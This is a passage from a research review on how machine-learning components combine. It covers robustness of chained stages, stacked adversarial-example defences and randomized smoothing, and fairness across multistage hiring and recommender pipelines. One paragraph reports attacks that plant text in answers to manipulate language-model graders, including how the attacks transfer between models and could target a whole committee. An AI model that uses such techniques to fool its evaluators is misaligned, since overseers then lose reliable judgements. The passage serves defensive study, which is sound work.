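Using the formula requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of documents, and values for the constants. For neural networks, the constants usually have to be estimated from samples, such as pairs of similar questions. Maloyan points out that the largest ratio in a sample can be smaller than the true constant but never larger, so the formula then gives only an estimate, without a guarantee.

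### When the first stage's output does not change at all

Maloyan proves that if the first of two deterministic stages returns exactly the same output under every allowed change to its input, the chain does too. The second stage receives an identical input and so returns an identical output, however fragile it is, which means the guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant. The chain is therefore robust on at least as large a share of inputs as its first stage. The share can be larger because the second stage may map different outputs of the first to the same result.

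The lemma suits stages whose outputs are labels or categories. If the CV reader from the hiring example extracts "5 years of experience" from every slightly altered version of a CV, later stages receive the same input each time. The lemma no longer applies if the reader extracts 5.0 from one version and 4.9 from another, and a later cut-off at 5 years would then turn that small difference into a different decision. In the scaling example, the first stage's output changes with every change to its input, so the lemma guarantees nothing. It is also of little use for free text, because a language model will often reword its answer when someone rewords the question.

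The order of the stages also matters. A robust second stage does not make the chain robust, because a fragile first stage can pass it a completely different input.

The argument fails when a component is random, even if the first stage is perfectly stable. Suppose the second stage answers yes to an input 90% of the time and no the other 10%. Two runs on that input will disagree 18% of the time. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, though developers can switch this off.

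Feedback causes a different problem. If the second stage sends its output back to the first, the first stage processes that output together with the original input. Testing the first stage's stability on the original input alone does not cover this combination.

### Stacked defences

Engineers have also tried to build a robust system by stacking several weak defences. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of attacks would get past all three.

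He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this hope against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and looks for a change that defeats all of them together. They studied three combinations:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.
- A group of specialists contains one classifier for all classes and others for subsets that attackers' images often confuse. Disagreement among them is a warning sign.
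- A set of three detectors, designed by separate research groups, rejects an image if any one of them raises an alarm.

In their attack, He and colleagues searched numerically for a small change that would cause a wrong answer without triggering any part of the defence. For the specialists, this meant that every classifier able to output the chosen wrong class had to output it. They measured the size of the changes as Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

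| Combination | Images | Average change, no defence | Average change, best single part | Average change, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The search defeated feature squeezing and the specialists on every image. Feature squeezing's designers had reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against attackers who did not adapt. All of these changes are small according to He and colleagues, but a change of 4.76 amounts to about 0.17 per pixel on MNIST, which is probably visible.

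Feature squeezing was easier to defeat on CIFAR-10 than colour reduction alone, which seems odd. An image that gets past the combination must produce nearly the same output with and without colour reduction, so it should normally defeat colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the robust radius, so some of the apparent gains from defences may also come from an imperfect search.

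Combining the detectors helped little because their failures overlapped. Images built to fool the detector by Metzen and colleagues also fooled the other two 92% and 51% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images built to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on different data.

A system that rejects an image when any detector raises an alarm is at least as hard to attack as its strongest detector, since the attacker still has to get past that one. But false alarms add up. If each of three detectors wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images, the system may reject up to 15% of them.

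### Averages and votes

Averaging can make a combined decision less robust even when every network keeps its own decision. Suppose one network gives class A a probability of 90%, which a small change to the input lowers to 60%. A second network gives class A 30% both times, so its decision is class B. Neither network's decision changes, but the average for class A falls from 60% to 45%, and the combined decision flips from A to B. This can't happen if both networks choose the same class before and after the change. Maloyan proves a similar result for votes: if more than half of a committee's members keep the same decision under every allowed change, so does the committee.

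That result concerns one input at a time. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs on which a classifier is robustly correct, can fall when classifiers vote. Suppose three classifiers are all robustly correct on the same 40% of inputs, and each is the only robustly correct one on a further 20%. Each then has a robust accuracy of 60%. But on the 60% of inputs where only one classifier is robustly correct, an attacker may be able to push the other two to the same wrong answer, which would leave the committee with a robust accuracy of only 40%.

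Measured results have been better than this worst case. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, worked with adversarial training, which hardens a network by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. They allowed changes of up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale for each colour value, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 500-step attack:

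| System | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 2% |
| One hardened network | 44% |
| Two networks hardened separately, then averaged | 47% |
| One hardened network of about twice the size | 47% |
| Two networks hardened together as one system | 52% |

Averaging two separately hardened networks gained 3 points, no more than a single larger network did, while hardening the average itself gained 8. In a system of four networks trained this way, the members scored 24% to 44% when attacked alone and the whole system scored about 50%, so testing the members separately would have underestimated the system.

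The best case for large stacks comes from *ATHENA* (2020). Meng, Su and colleagues trained 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation, shifting or compression, and combined the outputs for each dataset. Larger and more varied collections generally made fewer errors against attackers who did not know about the defence. When the attacker knew about it, the error rate was mostly only 10% to 20% lower than with no defence. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the attack in this test takes a single step, and He and colleagues had warned that such attacks can fail where longer searches succeed. The defence did make each attack about five times slower to compute.

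Language models that grade other models' answers raise similar questions. In Maloyan's tests, an attack that planted text in the answers manipulated one such model, Gemma-3-4B, in 73.8% of cases. A committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. But the failures were far from independent, since attacks built for one openly available model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. An attacker who optimises against the whole committee may therefore do better than one who targets a single member.

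### Defences against different threats

Developers may also want to protect one model against several threats at once, such as altered inputs, poisoned training data and theft. Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built software to test combinations of defences automatically. They surveyed 35 published defences and used 11 of them in more than 700 combinations. Of the rest, 11 had no public code, and others did not run or did not fit the set-up. All tests used one small network and CIFAR-10.

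Most of these defences change the training data or the model itself, so a later one can undo an earlier one. For example, adversarial training tends to erase watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let an owner prove a model is theirs. Sharma and colleagues looked at 15 pairs of defences that earlier researchers had studied and found that 8 conflicted, meaning that at least one measure of performance fell by more than a set threshold.

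The stage at which a defence acted mattered. Removing suspicious examples from the data before adversarial training markedly improved both defences, whereas trying to repair the finished model afterwards conflicted with adversarial training. Order also mattered, though sometimes only when another defence was added. Data cleaning and watermarking worked equally well in either order on their own, but when adversarial training followed, it was better to clean the data first.

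Two defences against the same threat could also reinforce each other. Hardening a model both during and after training made it much more robust than doing either alone. Adding an explainability tool to a stack of five defences also appeared to raise accuracy under attack by more than 5%. This may well be noise, because such tools normally only inspect a finished model to explain its decisions.

### A guarantee from parts that have none

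Combining parts can also create robustness that none of them has. Randomized smoothing does this by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy and returning the most frequent answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) traces its guarantee to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the classifier gives the top class to a share $p > 0.5$ of all possible noisy copies, no change with Euclidean size below

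$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% guarantees 1.16.

The guarantee rests on a probabilistic analogue of Maloyan's lemma. If two images are close, their noisy copies have largely overlapping distributions, and no later step that uses only the noisy copy can make them easier to tell apart. In the worst case, the classifier separates the top class from the rest by a flat boundary at right angles to the change. A change of size $s$ then lowers the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma)$, which stays above one half exactly when $s$ is below the radius in the formula. The guarantee does not require the classifier itself to be robust. Testers cannot check all noisy copies, so they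 estimate $p$ from a large sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes $p$ low and the radius small or zero. In 2020 Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues later used diffusion models as the denoiser, which they do very well because they generate images by removing noise step by step.

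*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure. Diffusion models take an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with a matching amount of noise, so the builder picks the $\alpha$ for which $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.8. The diffusion model then cleans the noisy image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs to be robust on its own or to be retrained. Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes up to 0.5. That was 30 percentage points more than the earlier denoisers achieved.

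The diffusion denoiser and the classifier still have to suit each other. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images that differ systematically from its training images. A classifier's accuracy on clean images therefore overstates its accuracy on denoised ones. Training the classifier to handle these errors significantly raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to the highest levels reported at the time.

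Extra denoising steps do not always help, because they add randomness of their own, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy image offsets this randomness and raises certified accuracy, but lowers ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation, since each image may need thousands of passes through a large diffusion model. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need. The guarantee also covers only small changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a change of 0.5 is less than a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, although an attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels, where it would be easier to see.

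## Fair classifiers combined into unfair systems, from 2017

Two classifiers can each satisfy demographic parity and still violate it when combined. Parity requires each classifier to accept the same share of every group, but it does not require both classifiers to accept the same people.

### One acceptance or two

In an example by Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the members are certain of acceptance and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 75%, so a single decision satisfies parity. If everyone instead faces two independent decisions with these same chances, the rates are as follows:

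| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 75% | 75% |
| At least one acceptance out of two | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Two acceptances out of two | 62.5% | 56.25% |

Group A does worse if one acceptance is enough, as when a student needs only one college place, because a second chance doesn't help people who were certain to get the first acceptance. It does better if a person needs both acceptances, as with two successive hiring filters, because the second filter doesn't reject those people.

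The disadvantage always changes sides in this way. For any two decisions,

$$P(\text{at least one}) + P(\text{both}) = P(\text{first}) + P(\text{second}).$$

If both decisions satisfy parity, the right side is the same for each group, here 1.5. So whatever a group loses in one row of the table, it gains in the other. An auditor who knows only that both classifiers satisfy parity can't tell which group the system will favour, or by how much.

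The gap can be far larger than in this example. Suppose two filters in series each pass half of each group, but they pass the same half of the first group and opposite halves of the second. The system then accepts 50% of the first group and nobody from the second. This could happen if one filter requires a formal degree and the other requires practical experience, and degrees and experience go together in the first group but not in the second. Comparing the two groups' pass rates for each filter separately, among all applicants, would not reveal the problem.

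### Auditing each stage on the people who reach it

A different audit does reveal it. By the chain rule of probability, the share of group $a$ that passes both filters is

$$P(\text{pass both} \mid a) = P(\text{pass first} \mid a) \times P(\text{pass second} \mid \text{passed first}, a).$$

If each factor is the same across groups, so is the product. Under gating, exact parity at every stage therefore gives exact parity overall, however many stages there are, as long as the auditor tests each stage on the people who reach it. In the extreme example, the second filter fails this audit because it passes everyone who reaches it from the first group and nobody from the second.

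Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) state this result for both parity and equal opportunity in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*. For equal opportunity, the auditor counts only qualified people at every stage. They also show that the auditor can equivalently compare the share of each group's original applicants who remain after each stage.

An audit of this kind evaluates a filter as part of one particular pipeline. If the firm replaces the first filter, different people reach the second, and the second filter's old audit result no longer applies. So the vendor of the second filter can't run the test once for all its customers.

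When each stage of a pipeline is near parity, the whole pipeline is guaranteed only a weaker degree of parity, which one can compute. If one group's pass rate is 90% of the other's at each of three stages, its final rate is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the other's, so the pipeline violates the 80% rule even though each stage satisfies it. Three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93 to keep the final ratio at 80% or more.

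*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proved this multiplication rule for a version of equal opportunity that lets a firm deliberately favour a minority. Its example is a firm that receives 90 applications from a majority group and 10 from a minority, interviews 20 people and hires 2. The groups have the same share of qualified applicants, and the firm selects only qualified people. In the table below, a factor of 3 means that a qualified minority applicant is three times as likely to pass that stage as a qualified majority applicant.

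| Factor at interview stage | Factor at hiring stage | Expected interviews, majority and minority | Expected hires, majority and minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15 and 5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15 and 5 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3 and 0.7 | 1.8 and 0.2 |

The firm can apply the preference at either stage without changing the expected hires. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept it more readily at the interview stage. In the last two rows, the stages are unfair in opposite directions, but the minority still gets 10% of the hires, equal to its share of applicants. So a system can be fair even if one of its components fails a fairness test.

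These figures are averages, though, and actual results can differ widely from them when the numbers are small. In the last row, the firm interviews fewer than one minority applicant on average. When it interviews none, a preference at the hiring stage cannot help.

The rule for equal opportunity also requires every stage to use the same definition of "qualified". Bower and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, since different people with different goals often run the stages. Suppose each group has 100 people who would do the job well. In one group 90 of them have a well-written CV, and in the other only 60 do, because fewer of them got advice on writing one. The first stage passes everyone with a well-written CV, and the second hires every capable person it interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own definition of "qualified", but the firm hires 90% of the capable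 people in one group and 60% in the other.

Recommendation systems often work in stages too, with a first model retrieving candidate items and a later one ranking them. According to *From Models to Systems* (2024), results on hiring pipelines apply directly to such systems if items have a single kind of qualification, but the retrieval stage is harder to judge when items have several kinds.

### Similar people and repeated decisions

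In the first example, the group averages don't show an improvement in fairness between individuals. When one acceptance is enough, a second decision raises the weaker half of group A from a 50% to a 75% chance of acceptance and leaves the stronger half at 100%. The chances of every pair of people end up closer together than before. Dwork and Ilvento regard the violation of parity here as a technicality. A classifier could avoid it by treating all of these people alike, but that would discard useful information about group A.

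Individual fairness, which limits how far the chances of two similar people may differ, can fail as well. Say two people have chances $p_u$ and $p_v$ in each of two independent decisions. The gap between their chances of at least one acceptance is

$$|p_u - p_v|\,(2 - p_u - p_v),$$

and the gap between their chances of two acceptances is

$$|p_u - p_v|\,(p_u + p_v).$$

The two factors in brackets add up to 2, so one of them is above 1 unless both equal 1. If the original gap was the largest that individual fairness allows, the gap in one of the two combinations will usually exceed the limit. This happens when both chances are low and one acceptance is enough, or when both are high and people need two.

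Dwork and Ilvento use the first formula to prove that, for nearly any measure of similarity between people, some classifiers that are individually fair on their own violate individual fairness when combined so that one acceptance is enough. The only exceptions are measures under which every two people are either identical or as different as possible. In one of their examples, one student has a 50% chance at each of two colleges and another has a 1% chance at each. Their chances of getting at least one place are 75% and about 2%, so the gap between them grows from 49 to 73 percentage points.

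Further applications eventually close the gap, because both students' chances of at least one acceptance approach 100%. For students with chances of 50% and 10% at each college, the gap starts at 40 points, peaks at 60 with three applications, and falls below 40 only with the ninth. Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, so the problem matters in practice. They think the problem is unlikely in advertising, where the same decision recurs many times, unless the system excludes some people altogether.

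They also found a condition under which the problem cannot occur. Suppose a system and a new classifier are both individually fair, and each gives everyone at least a 50% chance. Then adding the classifier, so that people need an acceptance from either one, keeps the whole individually fair. To see why, let $q$ and $q'$ be a person's chances of rejection by the system and by the classifier, all of them at most one half, and let $D$ be the largest difference allowed between $u$ and $v$. The gap between $u$ and $v$ is then

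$$|q_u q'_u - q_v q'_v| \le q_u\,|q'_u - q'_v| + q'_v\,|q_u - q_v| \le \tfrac12 D + \tfrac12 D = D.$$

Everyone now has at least a 75% chance, so the builder can add another such classifier in the same way. A group of selective colleges can meet the condition jointly, even though each college alone does not, if the group as a whole is individually fair and gives every applicant at least a 50% chance of a place. By the same argument, filters in series stay individually fair if nobody has more than a 50% chance of passing any one of them.

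All of this assumes that everyone faces the same decisions. Suppose two equally good students each have a 50% chance at every college. If one can afford two application fees and the other only one, their chances of a place are 75% and 50%.

Combining decisions of different kinds causes further problems. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university's admissions office accepting ten students with the same academic record, only two of whom can pay the fees without aid. The financial aid office then gives each of the ten the same chance, say 40%, of being offered a full package. Both offices treat all ten alike, but two students are certain to be able to attend and the other eight each have a 40% chance. Whether this is unfair depends on which differences between students should affect the final outcome, and that can't be determined from either office's own standard.

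### Competing for one slot

Classifiers can also interfere with each other when they serve unrelated purposes. On a web page with room for one advertisement, an advertiser of household goods and one of jobs may both want to reach the same person. Let $g_u$ be the chance that the goods advertiser bids for person $u$, and assume that it always outbids the other. If $u$ and $v$ are equally qualified, the job advertiser has to bid for both with the same probability $j$. Their chances of seeing the job advertisement are

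$$(1 - g_u)\,j \quad\text{and}\quad (1 - g_v)\,j.$$

The chances that $u$ and $v$ see the job advertisement differ whenever $g_u$ and $g_v$ do, and the goods advertiser can fairly treat the two people differently if they differ as shoppers. With $j = 0.8$, $g_u = 0.6$ and $g_v = 0.1$, $u$ sees the job advertisement 32% of the time and $v$ sees it 72% of the time, even though fairness for jobs requires equal chances.

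Dwork and Ilvento extend this short proof to every method of choosing the winner, including random ones. For any two tasks, again except with all-or-nothing measures of similarity, some pair of individually fair classifiers becomes unfair in at least one task when they compete. The example relies on a common situation in which two people are alike for one purpose and different for another.

They offer a remedy called RandomizeThenClassify. For each person, the platform picks one task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If it picks the job advertiser with probability $x$, the chance of seeing the job advertisement is $x$ times what it would be without competition. All gaps between people's chances shrink by the same factor, so they stay within the limit. The platform can run the procedure by itself, without the advertisers cooperating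 or sharing anything.

The drawback is that many slots stay empty. If the platform tosses a fair coin in the example, each person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time. But the slot is empty for $u$ in 30% of cases and for $v$ in 55%, compared with 8% and 18% when the advertisers compete directly.

A second remedy changes only the losing advertiser's behaviour. In the example, the slot is free for the job advertiser 40% of the time with $u$ and 90% of the time with $v$. If the advertiser ignores five in nine of its opportunities with $v$, both people see the advertisement 32% of the time. The advertiser must know how often the slot is free for each person, and the remedy makes the rates equal only by showing the advertisement to $v$ less often.

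Correcting outcomes for groups instead of individuals can hide the problem. Suppose a job advertiser wants to reach 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of the women are new mothers. Advertisers of household goods bid so much for new mothers that they always win. The job advertiser reaches 60% of everyone else, or 60 men and 36 women. To close the gap, it bids more for women and reaches all 60 who are not new mothers. The advertisement now reaches 60% of the men and 60% of the women, but still none of the new mothers.

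Dwork and Ilvento describe this case, without the numbers, as a danger specific to composition. An employer can check for parity within smaller groups only if it knows who belongs to them. The law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent, even though the household goods advertiser may legitimately use such data, and the employer then cannot see which women it is failing to reach.

### Teams and limited places

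So far each person's outcome has depended only on decisions about that person. When places are limited, it also depends on who else applies. An employer who interviews people in the order they apply and stops once the job is filled may judge each of them fairly, but those who heard about the job early, perhaps through friends at the company, have a better chance of getting it.

Dwork and Ilvento show that an employer who knows the full list of applicants can fill a fixed number of places fairly by going through the list in random order, applying an individually fair classifier to each person and stopping when all the places are taken. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, the employer accepts them all. No fair method exists if the employer has to decide as people arrive, doesn't know how many will come and can't rule out the worst possible order.

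The problem is harder when people pass a stage in groups. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that first hires a team and later promotes people within it. For example, the company might toss a coin to hire either the first two or the last two of four equally good candidates, giving each a 50% chance of a job. A manager then promotes both members of the first pair if they were hired, but neither member of the second pair. The hiring is individually fair, and the manager treats the members of each team equally, but the first two candidates have a 50% chance of promotion and the last two have none.

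Auditing the second stage on the people who reach it was enough for parity, but it does not help if the auditor only compares members of the same team. The unfairness can arise without malice. A company might put every minority employee on a team with a more experienced colleague as a mentor. If it later promotes the best performer in each team, the minority employees will rarely be promoted.

One could test the whole pipeline instead. Dwork and colleagues agree that this would catch the unfairness, but object that it gives little guidance on how to design either stage. It also ties the stages together, so the company would have to retest everything whenever it changed its promotion policy.

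Even an end-to-end test requires a choice of what to compare. Suppose two candidates each have a 10% chance of being hired, but once hired, one is certain to be promoted and the other never will be. Their overall chances of promotion are 10% and 0%. A test that tolerates gaps of 10 points would pass this pipeline, even though one job offer is worth much more than the other. Dwork and colleagues suggest comparing overall chances when the stages follow each other quickly, as with CV screening and interviews, and chances after hiring when promotion comes much later.

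Their own solution is to design the hiring stage to work with a whole family of later policies. Suppose the company promises only that if one team member is replaced with a similar person, whoever holds that place will be treated similarly. It is then enough for hiring to meet one more condition: of any two candidates, the one with the better overall chance of a job must be at least as likely to complete any given team. The final chances of two people can differ by at most about twice what individual fairness allows, because hiring and promotion can each add the allowed difference once. This is the weaker form of composition, and the hiring stage can be designed without knowing which policy the company will use, as long as the promise holds.

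The company needs a different procedure to equalise chances after hiring as well. It gives each candidate a weight, with similar weights for similar people, and tosses a coin for each candidate, using the weight as the probability of heads. If enough candidates get heads to fill the places, it chooses the team at random from among them. Otherwise it starts again.

Small changes to this procedure can make it unfair, such as repeating the tosses until exactly the right number of candidates get heads. Suppose there are 10 places, 9 candidates with weight 1 and 50 with weight 0.9. The 9 always get in, and the other 50 compete for the one remaining place, so each of them has a 2% chance, although their weights are only 0.1 lower.

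### The price of fairness at every stage

Parity at every stage guarantees parity at the end, but it is not the only way to get there. A firm could let the first stage favour one group and correct for it at the second. Emelianov and colleagues calculated how much a firm gives up if it insists on fairness at every stage. They measured success by precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices, and defined the price of local fairness as

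$$\frac{\text{best precision with fairness at the end only}}{\text{best precision with fairness at every stage}}.$$

The price is never below 1, because a selection that is fair at every stage is also fair at the end. It is at most 1 divided by the share of good candidates among all applicants, because choosing people at random is fair at every stage and has a precision equal to that share, and no selection can have a precision above 100%. By a similar argument, the price is also at most 1 divided by the share of applicants selected, or 3.33 for a firm that selects 30%.

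Emelianov and colleagues measured the price on three standard datasets of census records, criminal defendants and loan applicants. They reduced each dataset to a few yes-or-no features, revealed some at a first stage and the rest at a second, and finally selected 30% of people. In the worst cases the price reached 1.6. They describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but a ratio of 1.6 means a loss of 37.5%. When they required fairness only at the end, the groups' pass rates at the first stage differed by up to 60 percentage points.

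Both numbers depend on when the algorithm is given each person's group. If it has this information from the start, requiring fairness at every stage usually lowers the quality of the selection only slightly. If it doesn't have it at the first stage, a selection designed to be fair only at the end is usually close to fair at the first stage too. A firm can therefore often make good selections while staying close to fair at every stage, although in some cases where the algorithm was given the group only at the second stage, the loss of quality and the first-stage gap were both large. The calculations assume that the firm knows exactly how likely each kind of applicant is to be a good choice, but real firms have to estimate this, often from biased records.

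In *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) consider an employer who gives each candidate a series of tests. If the tests are noisier for one group than for another, giving everyone the same number of tests and applying the same rule leads to different outcomes for the two groups. Giving more tests to the group with noisier results can make the error rates equal, but then the groups go through different procedures.

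In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) study pipelines that end in an accurate but expensive test, such as a full interview. They point out that even a slight gap between groups before this stage can have a large effect, even if the interview is perfectly fair to everyone who gets one. If 31% of the remaining candidates in one group are suitable and 30% in the other, a firm that wants the most good hires per interview would interview only candidates from the first group, as long as there were enough of them.

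### Equal shortlists

Exact parity also guarantees little about who is hired when there are only a few positions. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of 100 qualified applicants for three positions. If 90 of them belong to a majority group and the employer draws the three at random, every applicant has the same 3% chance. Parity and equal opportunity both hold, but all three positions go to the majority 73% of the time.

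An alternative is equal selection, which requires selecting the same number of people from each group, however many apply. It conflicts with individual fairness when the groups differ in size. Dwork and Ilvento give an example that amounts to filling 20 places from a group of 10 and a group of 50, with the same spread of ability in both. If each group gets half the places, everyone in the smaller group gets in, compared with 20% of the larger group.

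Some firms apply equal selection only to the shortlist, because US law prohibits quotas for the final hires. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this may change nothing, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. In the paper's model, an algorithm scores applicants and shortlists equal numbers of men and women, and a manager then scores the shortlist and hires everyone above a single cut-off. The result depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores.

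For example, an algorithm might shortlist the 10 best men and the 10 best women from 70 men and 30 women with the same spread of ability, and a manager might then hire 10 people from the shortlist. If the manager's scores are identical to the algorithm's, the manager will hire the 10 best applicants overall, typically about seven men and three women. These people are all on the shortlist, but they would have been hired without it. The extra women on the shortlist have lower scores than the men, so the manager doesn't hire them. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the shortlisted women do as well with the manager as the men, and on average half the hires are women.

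Under this model, a screening algorithm trained to imitate the manager makes the equal shortlist less effective. It also lowers the average quality of the hires, if the accuracy of the algorithm and the manager is held fixed, because the manager's judgement then adds less new information. The model also implies fewer women among the hires if the algorithm predicts the manager's opinion less accurately for women than for men.

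In simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms, Parasurama and Ipeirotis found that equal shortlists had little effect for some jobs and more for others, mainly because the correlation varied. They propose an algorithm that looks for candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but who would still be competitive by the manager's standards. In the simulations, it substantially increased women's share of hires with little loss of quality. The algorithm works only if whoever builds the first stage has a good idea of how the manager judges candidates in the second.

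## How often fair parts make an unfair system, from 2019

Dwork and Ilvento's theorems do not establish how often companies build unfair systems out of fair classifiers. Wang, Thain and colleagues studied this question at Google in *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019). They agree that combining fair components does not guarantee a fair system, but they regard the counterexamples as worst cases. In a large recommender system, they found that correcting each component separately removed most of the unfairness.

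### Two fair scores and an unfair ranking

Their example is a website that recommends books. One model predicts the chance that a user clicks on a book, another predicts the rating a user would give after clicking, and the system ranks books by the product. Clicks alone would reward clickbait, and ratings alone would push up books that nobody wants to open. Suppose there are four books:

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
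|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each group gets one of the top two places if the website ranks by either score alone, but white authors get both if it ranks by the product of the two scores.

The reason lies in how the two scores vary together. For any two scores $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

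Both groups average 0.25 on both scores, so the first term is 0.0625 for each. The covariance is −0.0225 for the non-white authors, whose most clickable book has the worst rating, and −0.0025 for the white authors. Testing one score at a time cannot detect this difference.

### When fairness does compose

Wang and colleagues also proved that fair components produce a fair ranking under certain conditions. Suppose that only the top half of the ranking gets users' attention, and that the logarithm of each score has the same median in both groups. If these logarithms and their sum are symmetrically distributed within each group, the product of the scores also has the same median in both groups, so each group gets its proportional share of the top half.

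In the proof, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but this is not generally true of medians. In a symmetric distribution the mean and median are equal, so the median of the sum is the sum of the medians, which is the same for both groups. The four books do not meet the conditions, because the median click score is 0.25 in both groups but the medians of the logarithms correspond to scores of 0.20 and 0.245.

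Wang and colleagues then tried this on artificial data, with 1,000 items in each group and one group scoring higher on both components. This time they used a finer measure of exposure, in which position $r$ counts for $r^{-0.65}$, so tenth place is worth 22% of first place. The gap is the difference between the two groups' exposures, divided by their total. To simulate a fair component, they gave each item in the lower-scoring group the score of the item with the same rank in the higher-scoring group.

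| Component corrected | Gap, independent scores | Gap, scores negatively correlated in the weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| First | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.04, in the other direction | 0.25 |

Correcting both components nearly closed the gap when their scores were independent, but about half of it remained when the scores were negatively correlated. The spread of the combined scores is a likelier explanation for the remaining gap than the loss of symmetry that Wang and colleagues propose, because the combined scores in this dataset should still be close to symmetric. If items that score high on one component tend to score low on the other, few items have a very high product. The two groups can then have the same median while one of them takes most of the top places, which count the most.

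### Testing a correction before making it

Engineers can run the same simulation on the recorded scores of a real system. Before retraining anything, they can estimate the effect of correcting one component or all of them. Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual testing.

The researchers tested the method on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They ranked people by the product of four numbers: the amount of credit, age, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants. The exposure gap between men and women started at 0.216. Correcting one component reduced it to between 0.170 and 0.197, and correcting all four reduced it to 0.071. No bank would score customers this way, so the result is better evidence about the method than about lending.

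The more important test was on a production recommender with three components, which predict clicks and two signals of user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues measured fairness using pairs of items, one from group A and one from group B, where a user had clicked on only one of the two. They checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. The gap is the difference in this accuracy between pairs where the clicked item came from group A and pairs where it came from group B.

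| Component corrected | Accuracy, group A clicked | Accuracy, group B clicked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 74.1% | 15.5 |
| Clicks | 64.7% | 74.1% | 9.4 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 66.7% | 74.1% | 7.4 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 62.0% | 74.1% | 12.1 |
| All three | 76.3% | 74.1% | 2.2 |

In the last row, every component has a gap of exactly zero, but the system has a gap of 2.2 points. So combining fair components did not produce a strictly fair system here either, though the gap was small.

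These corrections rely on knowing which items users clicked, so a live system could not apply them. Wang and colleagues therefore also retrained the components, adding a penalty for treating the two kinds of pair differently. Retraining a single component left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, while retraining all three independently left a gap of 1.3 points.

The paper attributes the good result to correlation among most of the components. If two components always rank the same item of a pair first, the product of their scores does too, so it has the same accuracy as each of them. The less often they agree, the less we can infer about the system's fairness from theirs. The evidence comes from one recommender and one pair of groups, which the paper does not name, so it doesn't give a failure rate for recommenders in general. But the test takes few resources, and other companies can run it on their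 own systems.

### Ensembles that help one group more

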